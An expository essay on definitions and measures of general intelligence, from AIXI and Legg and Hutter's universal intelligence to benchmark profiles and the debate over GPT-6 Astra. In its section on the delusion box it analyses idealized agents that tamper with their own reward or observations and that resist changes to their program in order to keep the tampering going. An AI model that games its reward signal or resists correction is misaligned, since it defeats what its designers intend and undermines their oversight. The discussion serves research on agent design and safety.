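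The first four axioms guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history, which an agent with limited memory couldn't track. Those four therefore matter most for universal intelligence, and a goal like the taxi firm's still fails them. It is debatable whether the fault lies in the hypothesis or in the goal. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality that people can have rational goals and pursue them badly. Completeness looks like the weakest axiom, since someone may be unable to compare justice with mercy, which is different from finding them equally good.

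### AIXI without a reward signal

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* lets AIXI maximize any continuous function of the history instead of total reward. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. The paper gives the example of a button that works only once and yields a value of 1 − 1/*t* if pressed at step *t*. Pressing it one step later always yields slightly more, but never pressing it yields nothing.

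Moving beyond rewards raises a problem because AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. This happens because some of its programs stop printing, and no algorithm can exclude them all. Suppose that after 01010101, programs that print 0 next have 0.90 of the weight and programs that print 1 have 0.04. The other 0.06 belongs to programs that never print again.

One interpretation is that the agent has a 6% chance of dying. Another is that those programs have failed to make a prediction, so their weight could belong to either symbol. One can also ignore them and rescale the rest, which raises the probability of a 0 to about 0.957.

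If the missing probability means death, the designer has to decide how to value a life that ends early, but if it means ignorance, the agent needs a rule for acting on incomplete probabilities. The paper examines a cautious rule that assigns the missing probability to the worst possible future. Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, half of the remaining probability goes missing before the reward arrives, so the first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on.

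| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means the worst possible future |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The best policy depends on how missing probability is interpreted. If it means death, the payments end, so action 2 is the worse choice. If it means the worst possible future, the payments continue at 1 per step, the smallest reward in this environment, so action 2 is better. The two interpretations would give the same values if a reward of 0 were possible and none were negative. If all rewards were negative, an agent that equated missing probability with death would try to increase it, since dying would stop its losses.

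*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument for the death interpretation, but concedes that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Specifying a goal for AIXI therefore requires more than saying which complete histories are good.

General utility functions are useful for designing agents but awkward for comparing them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Legg and Hutter's measure uses only rewards from the environment so that it doesn't favour agents just because their utility functions have high values. Otherwise, an agent whose function gave every history the maximum value would get a perfect score by doing nothing.

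### Objections to measuring by goals

Gamez would leave goals and rewards out of the measure. Many human goals, such as drinking beer and watching Netflix, require little intelligence, and clever people often choose goals so difficult that they end up with less reward. Measuring reward also mixes up intelligence with strength. If two agents make the same plan to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out, only that one gets the reward. An agent can also achieve some goals without doing anything. In an environment that switches at random between 0 and 1, it could adopt every possible pattern for the next 1,000 steps as a goal, and would be certain to achieve one of them.

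These objections are strongest against a measure that lets each agent choose its own goals. Legg and Hutter give every agent the same rewards in the same environments, so it doesn't matter that one person likes hard problems and another likes television. The objection about the rock is also weaker than it seems. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, so a fair test would give both minds the same body. That is easy for software but impossible for a dog and an octopus, so the objection still applies to the comparisons between species that Gamez wants to make.

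Gamez also argues that rewards mean nothing to a computer, for which a variable named "reward" is no different from one named "punishment". The names make no difference, but a program that chooses actions that raise one variable and lower the other gives the two different roles. Someone who watched the program for long enough could tell which was which.

### Goals in the eye of the observer

Sutton's own account of goals relies on an observer of this kind. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarizes a 2016 post in which Sutton asks how we can know whether something has a goal and borrows an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on how it relates to an observer. Someone who lives in a house will understand the thermostat best as trying to keep a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it needs to know how the mechanism works. Sutton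 calls a system goal-seeking if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms.

Letting a system's goals depend partly on the observer avoids any debate about whether a computer really wants anything. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then intelligence also depends partly on the observer.

The same behaviour can also fit opposite goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that if a reward function and a way of planning together explain someone's behaviour, the opposite reward and the opposite way of planning also explain it, and are about equally simple. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. We can usually guess which is true of a person because we know a lot about what people want, but we know much less about the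 goals of an unfamiliar machine.

Legg and Hutter choose the goals themselves instead of guessing what an agent's goals are. Their score measures how well the agent pursues the chosen goals, so a clever animal would do badly if it didn't want the treats used as rewards.

### An agent that controls its own reward

A goal chosen from outside works as intended only if the agent can't tamper with the signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They consider four idealized agents modelled on AIXI.

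An agent that maximizes reward would use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes and it can set the reward permanently to the maximum of 1. It needn't even be certain that the box exists. If *P* is the probability that it does, and *r* is the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it, the agent will use the box at the latest when

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

With an expected reward of 0.5, this happens when the probability reaches two thirds. An agent with a fixed goal would also use the box, because its goal is defined by its observations and it can write observations that satisfy the goal.

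An agent that aims to predict correctly would also use the box, programming it to show something simple that it can predict perfectly, such as an endless string of 0s. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by trying to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, would avoid using the box constantly, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau support these conclusions mostly with informal arguments, but the conclusions suggest that replacing reward with prediction won't solve the problem. Gamez objects that a program could raise its own reward variable, and a predictor can similarly improve its score by making its inputs easier to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent isn't an obvious replacement either, since it has no reason to do anything useful with what it learns.

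If the environment can also alter the agent's program, the reward-maximizing agent may behave exactly like an agent whose only objective is survival. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it only has to prevent changes to the program that keeps the box running.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a different remedy, which is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. A robot whose goal was a clean kitchen would then gain nothing by taping a photograph of a clean kitchen over its camera, because its model would still contain the dirty dishes. This requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has more urgent problems, such as harming itself because it misjudges what an object does.

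A score based on reward counts tampering as success. Universal intelligence adds up the reward that reaches the agent, so if an environment contains a delusion box, an agent that uses it to tamper with its reward gets the maximum score. One could defend this result, because the agent found the best solution to the problem as stated. But the score doesn't show whether the agent did what the environment's designer intended.

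*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) separates reward from performance by giving each test environment a performance function that the agent can't see. An agent that tampers with its reward can then score a high reward and still perform badly. However, poor performance on such a test may be the fault of whoever wrote the reward, so it isn't a clear sign of low intelligence.

### A reward derived from the environment

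McCane proposes *intervention complexity* to remove the need for a hand-written reward. It derives the reward from the environment and a resource such as program length, running time or energy. McCane presents it as a way to complete Legg and Hutter's framework without outside judgements about what is valuable.

The proposal measures intelligence along two dimensions. *Competence* is how well an agent does compared with the best possible performance, and *learning efficiency* is how quickly its competence improves with experience. Suppose the fastest way to reach a target takes 10 actions, and we measure competence by dividing 10 by the number of actions an agent takes. Over five attempts, one agent improves from 20 actions to 11, which raises its competence from 0.5 to 0.91. Another improves from 12 actions to 11, which raises its competence from 0.83 to 0.91. The second agent was better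 at the start, but the first learned faster. Legg and Hutter's total reward would combine starting competence and learning speed into one number, while Chollet's formula mainly measures learning.

The choice of resource determines whether the measure can be computed. McCane proves that it can be computed in polynomial time if the resource is the number of actions, which ARC-AGI-3 also counts. If the resource is program length, the measure is uncomputable without an oracle, a hypothetical source of correct answers. The difference between the values with and without the oracle shows how much information there is to learn.

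This gives a different reward for each resource, so someone still has to choose which resource to count. An agent that thinks for an hour and then reaches the target in 10 actions beats one that blunders there in 20 if we count actions, but it may lose if we count energy. The choice of reference machine raises a similar problem, because a different measure of simplicity could reverse a ranking. Still, choosing one resource for every environment leaves far less room for favouritism than writing a separate reward for each environment.

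## What counts as general

It is fairly easy to measure how well an agent achieves a given goal in one environment. To call the agent's intelligence *general*, we also have to decide which environments or tasks count, and how many of them it must handle. People use "general" in at least four senses.

- Universal: the agent does well across all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's score.
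- Broad: the agent can do most of the tasks that people do, or most of those they get paid for.
- Human-like: the agent has the same range of mental abilities as a person, such as memory, reasoning and vision.
- Adaptable: the agent can learn fields it knows nothing about.

A machine that could do every desk job in a large company but couldn't retain anything new would have broad intelligence. It wouldn't be adaptable, though, or human-like, because it would lack one of our main abilities. A bright ten-year-old couldn't do any of the jobs but could learn many of them in time. We have no reason to expect either the machine or the child to do especially well across all computable environments.

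Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI in a similar way. Some definitions require a system to do tasks straight away, and others require it to learn them. The tasks may be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Combining these distinctions gives eight possible definitions, without yet specifying how well the system must perform.

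### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said "we suck at" because our brains don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

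Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent in what it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system is, in theory, "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this because they approximate Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

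Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues answer Hassabis directly. They say they haven't confused universal intelligence with general intelligence in his sense, because they think humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is no longer hard, so they call him good at chess only by human standards.

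The argument about possible problems is correct, but it applies to every finite system, so it can't tell us whether a person is more general than a falcon. For example, a rule might give a yes or no answer for every setting of 100 switches. Unless the rule has some regularity, storing it takes a table with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) entries, which no brain or computer could hold. Nearly all possible rules lack such regularity, so any finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of them.

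Hassabis's argument has the opposite problem, because being able to run any program is too easy a standard to meet. BF, the eight-symbol language that Legg and Veness used for their test, can express any program if it has unlimited memory. A computer running BF still learns nothing until somebody writes a program that learns. People are impressive because they often find a good rule from little data, which doesn't follow from their being Turing machines.

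The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests, since both accept that finite minds specialize. LeCun describes what people can do within their limits, while Hassabis describes what the same kind of system could do without those limits.

### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues reject most existing definitions of AGI. They say a definition should describe something achievable, use the word "general" consistently, and give researchers a way to measure progress. They think Legg and Hutter's definition fails because no finite system could perform well in so many environments, and that definitions based on people fail because people aren't general.

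In objecting to Legg and Hutter, they overlook how the definition weights environments. By Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate, about sixteen simple environments carry 95% of the weight, so an agent could get close to the top score without handling most of the others. They don't raise this problem, though it is a serious one. In objecting to human-based definitions, they treat generality as all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, like height, people can be general compared with Deep Blue without being able to do everything. They reply that the wording matters because researchers who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them.

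*Superhuman adaptable intelligence* has been proposed as a replacement for AGI. A system with it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly the system acquires new skills. The paper proposing it acknowledges that this is close to Chollet's definition, but avoids calling it general or comparing it with human performance. The paper doesn't specify what makes a task useful, so someone still has to choose which tasks count, as with Goertzel's weights.

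They expect the best systems to be specialists, because an AI that folds both proteins and laundry has to divide its resources between them. Training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each if the tasks pull it in different directions. They cite AlphaFold, a system built only to predict the structures of proteins, which set a new standard of accuracy. (They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when all problems are equally likely.)

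GPT-6 Astra, a single model that does very well in both advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games, is evidence on the other side. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that such a model may specialize internally, as some networks do by sending different queries to different groups of parameters. But if every successful generalist turns out to be a collection of internal specialists, their prediction becomes hard to test.

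### Is the concept meaningful?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend the concept of general intelligence in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, although their ancestors rarely had to engineer anything more complicated than a spear. Humans have no special instinct for building aircraft and submarines, so something else must explain these achievements.

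They agree with LeCun that humans can't learn everything, and they give the same example of chess. But they think generality comes in degrees. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could also master chess and Atari video games, so they were more general than Deep Blue, though they couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

Yudkowsky and Soares would judge generality by how much a system learns rather than by how much it knows. Suppose Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to her office, the grocery store and the hardware store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her three routes. But a town with 20 places to visit has 380 possible trips from one place to another, and Beth can work out all of them. She could also avoid traffic or help plan another town.

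They admit that they can't formalize this, because they have no way of quantifying challenges and environments. Legg and Hutter's formula does quantify them, and so does Goertzel's once somebody supplies the weights. But there is no set of weights that most people would have reason to accept.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) does more harm than good. In *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), they call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance. They say definitions mostly suit the people offering them. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the mark at $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg said he had no short definition. Hanna and Bender argue that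 this vagueness matters because promises of AGI help to justify enormous investments and limits on regulation.

The profit test shows that a definition can be exact and still be bad, because a company could pass it by raising its prices without changing what its system can do. But Hanna and Bender's examples come from business and politics, and they don't show that a careful definition is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that people differ from falcons in some important way even if Hanna and Bender are right about how companies use the word.

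According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun argued in 2026 that real intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without prior training. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether to call this ability general, but all three would look for it in much the same way.

### DeepMind's levels

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grading system in 2023 that separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs. A system counts as either narrow or general, and its performance puts it on one of five levels. For a general system, the levels are roughly these:

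| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system must reach the median on most tasks to be Competent, which favors breadth over exceptional performance on fewer tasks. Suppose the list has 100 tasks. One system is at the 99th percentile on 40 of them and the 30th on the other 60. Another is at the 55th percentile on 60 tasks and the 10th on the other 40. The first has the higher average percentile, about 58 against 37, but only the second can be Competent.

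The result depends on what "most" means. If it means 70 tasks out of 100 rather than 51, neither system qualifies. It also depends on how one divides the list, since splitting one easy task into ten would give it ten times the weight. DeepMind has broken AGI down into ten cognitive dimensions to test, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese-language article on whether AGI has arrived.

### A profile of ten abilities

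In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by looking for test scores that tend to rise and fall together.

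Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
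| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections. The test covers only mental abilities, so it leaves out movement and touch, and it isn't meant to predict how much work a system could take over.

Anyone can mark a system by hand against the published descriptions, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no newer models.

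Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories. When the points are added up, the system still earns 9 for speed, although one may doubt that something unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that averaging lets exceptional ability in one area hide a complete lack of it in another.

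Hendrycks and colleagues can partly defend their scoring, since a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI and can't get there without memory. Scores below 100 can still mislead, because a system with nine perfect abilities and no memory would get 90 and seem nearly finished. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would avoid this, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero, and the measure would no longer show the improvement between them.

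Because psychologists drew up the list of abilities beforehand, a developer can't drop the ones its system scores badly on after seeing the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as a strength of the definition. It also points out that the test measures coverage of the ten areas rather than transfer to new situations, and that Hendrycks and colleagues don't make clear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. The theory doesn't specify how to adapt the tests for machines or how much weight each ability should have.

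Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. According to *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of an interview with five scholars, Alison Gopnik thinks people use different abilities for different problems, and that some of these abilities interfere with each other. Getting a particular result quickly, for example, is different from exploring for its own sake, as a child does by dropping things for hours to see what happens. If she is right, a single total may combine abilities that no agent can have in full at the same time.

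### Generality without much ability

Musser argues in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but could barely write. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo, who had co-designed the anytime test, and several colleagues published a way to measure the two dimensions separately.

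They start by giving every problem a difficulty, *h*. For each difficulty, *ψ*(*h*) is the share of problems that the agent solves. Its *capability*, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

An agent is fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. To measure how far an agent departs from this, let *H* be the average difficulty on the successful part of the curve. For a fully general agent, *H* is exactly half of Ψ. The *spread* is

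spread = √( (2*H* − Ψ) × Ψ )

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose difficulties run evenly from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only problems above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

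An agent that can solve all very easy problems but nothing harder is as general as possible, though not very capable. An agent that solves half the problems on a test might be a chess program, if half the problems are chess. Its failures on easy problems show that it is narrow, even if the tester doesn't know which problems are about chess. To measure Goertzel's intellectual breadth, by contrast, the tester must first divide the world into contexts.

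The researchers applied the metric to people, other animals and AI systems and found that some very specialized agents were highly capable, while some general ones weren't. On one set of reinforcement-learning problems, the AI systems were more general than the people. The tests measured skills the agents already had, so the results show how broad those skills were rather than how well the agents could learn.

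The main weakness is that somebody has to define difficulty. It can be based on the problem itself, such as its size or the memory it needs, or on how many people or machines solve it. The choice can change the result completely. For example, suppose a machine does long arithmetic perfectly but can't fold laundry, and a test is half arithmetic problems and half laundry problems. Most people find long arithmetic harder. If difficulty is based on their success rates, with laundry ranging from 0 to 5 and arithmetic from 5 to 10, the machine fails all the easy problems and has a generality of 0.14. If difficulty is based on the amount of computation instead, and this reverses the order, the same machine has infinite generality.

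The example is realistic, because problems that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa (*Moravec's paradox*). Choosing a measure of difficulty is much like choosing a reference machine in universal intelligence, where a different choice could reverse the ranking of two agents.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). In an interview, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Not long before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, 吴 reports.

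The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. On 10 September, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers have proposed, and concluded that no generally accepted test exists.

Astra's results on modern benchmarks were uneven:

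| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Expert questions in many fields | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

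吴 concludes that Astra does best when the rules are clear and the answers are easy to check, and that it still often fails at long, vague tasks. These figures fit that conclusion, but they don't directly give a profile of Astra's abilities. A score of 41% on a very hard benchmark may show more ability than 98% on an easier one. Comparing the scores would require knowing how people do on each benchmark, or having a common scale of difficulty.

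The older proposals cover a wider range of abilities. Turing's imitation game tests conversation, and the Lovelace Test tests whether a system can create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people are paid to do. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It says nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

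The comparison also includes ten very different tasks chosen by Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They said completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, so he has helped set two standards, and a system could meet one but not the other.

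The AGI Society also questions which system the claim concerns. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into formal language and checked it. If we credit Astra with everything OpenAI's models can do, we are judging the company's collection of systems rather than the one Brockman and Huang were talking about.

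### Later assessments

Most of the later assessments agree about what Astra can do but disagree about what "general" requires. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI and that the G "probably means there will never be a single test".

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years earlier. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". His reasons are that predicting text requires a lot of knowledge about the world and that people can ask a language model to do an open-ended range of things. He uses "general" in the broad sense and doesn't require a high level of skill.

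Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, has a more demanding standard, much closer to Chollet's. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet still learn and reason better. People don't meet that standard either. Goertzel told Musser that Astra worked faster than he could but had done nothing for him that he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His experience is useful evidence about one expert's work, but a system could fail to surpass him and still be more broadly able than most people.

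Forrester takes the opposite view from Marcus, that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent", and accuses critics of changing the criteria. Whether AGI had arrived by OpenAI's own definition was still unresolved at the end of October. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* pointed out that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work. A good result wouldn't have settled the question, because OpenAI's charter also requires a system to be highly autonomous.

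### What each account would need to know

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that a distant target can be clear in direction but become vague as one gets close. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London knows to head south, but on the outskirts, whether they have arrived depends on whether "London" means the postal district, the boroughs or everything inside the ring road. When the best-known AI was Deep Blue, it made no difference which of the four senses of "general" one used, because Deep Blue failed on all of them. Astra does well in some senses and not in others, so we now have to say which we mean.

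The formal accounts are more exact, but each needs information about Astra that the September announcements didn't include.

| Account | What we would need to know about Astra |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor | How accurate its forecasts are on many kinds of sequences, and whether to count its size |
| Universal intelligence | Which reference machine to use, and how much reward it earns in a fair sample of environments |
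| Pragmatic general intelligence | Which goals and environments matter, and how much weight each should get |
| Ng's definition | Which categories count, which samples it receives, and who judges the results |
| Chen's definition | Whether its successes come from its predictions, and what counts as a benefit for it |
| Chollet's definition | How much of each solution it already had from pretraining, and how much data it took to get there |
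| Wang's definition | Whether it can keep adapting in real time to tasks that nobody anticipated |

Some of these gaps are matters of fact. OpenAI knows how large Astra is and what it trained on, and outside researchers could test its forecasts. They could also run the test that Legg and Veness proposed. Legg and Veness's largest experiments used 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles, or a billion decisions per agent, which would cost $1 million at a tenth of a cent per decision. A smaller sample would be affordable but less precise.

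Experiments can't fill other gaps, such as which reference machine to use or how to weight different goals, so we have to choose. We also have to decide whether the software that preserves Astra's reasoning is part of the agent, since Astra's universal intelligence could be much higher with that software.

Even with all this information, we would only have a score. To say that AGI has arrived, we also need a threshold, usually human performance. But nobody knows how well people would score across all computable environments. Chollet's formula has the same difficulty, because it would require us to measure how much evolution and childhood contribute to an adult's skills. DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability profile avoid this by starting from human performance, so they are the easiest to use for checking a claim like Huang's. However, abilities that people don't have count for little in either.
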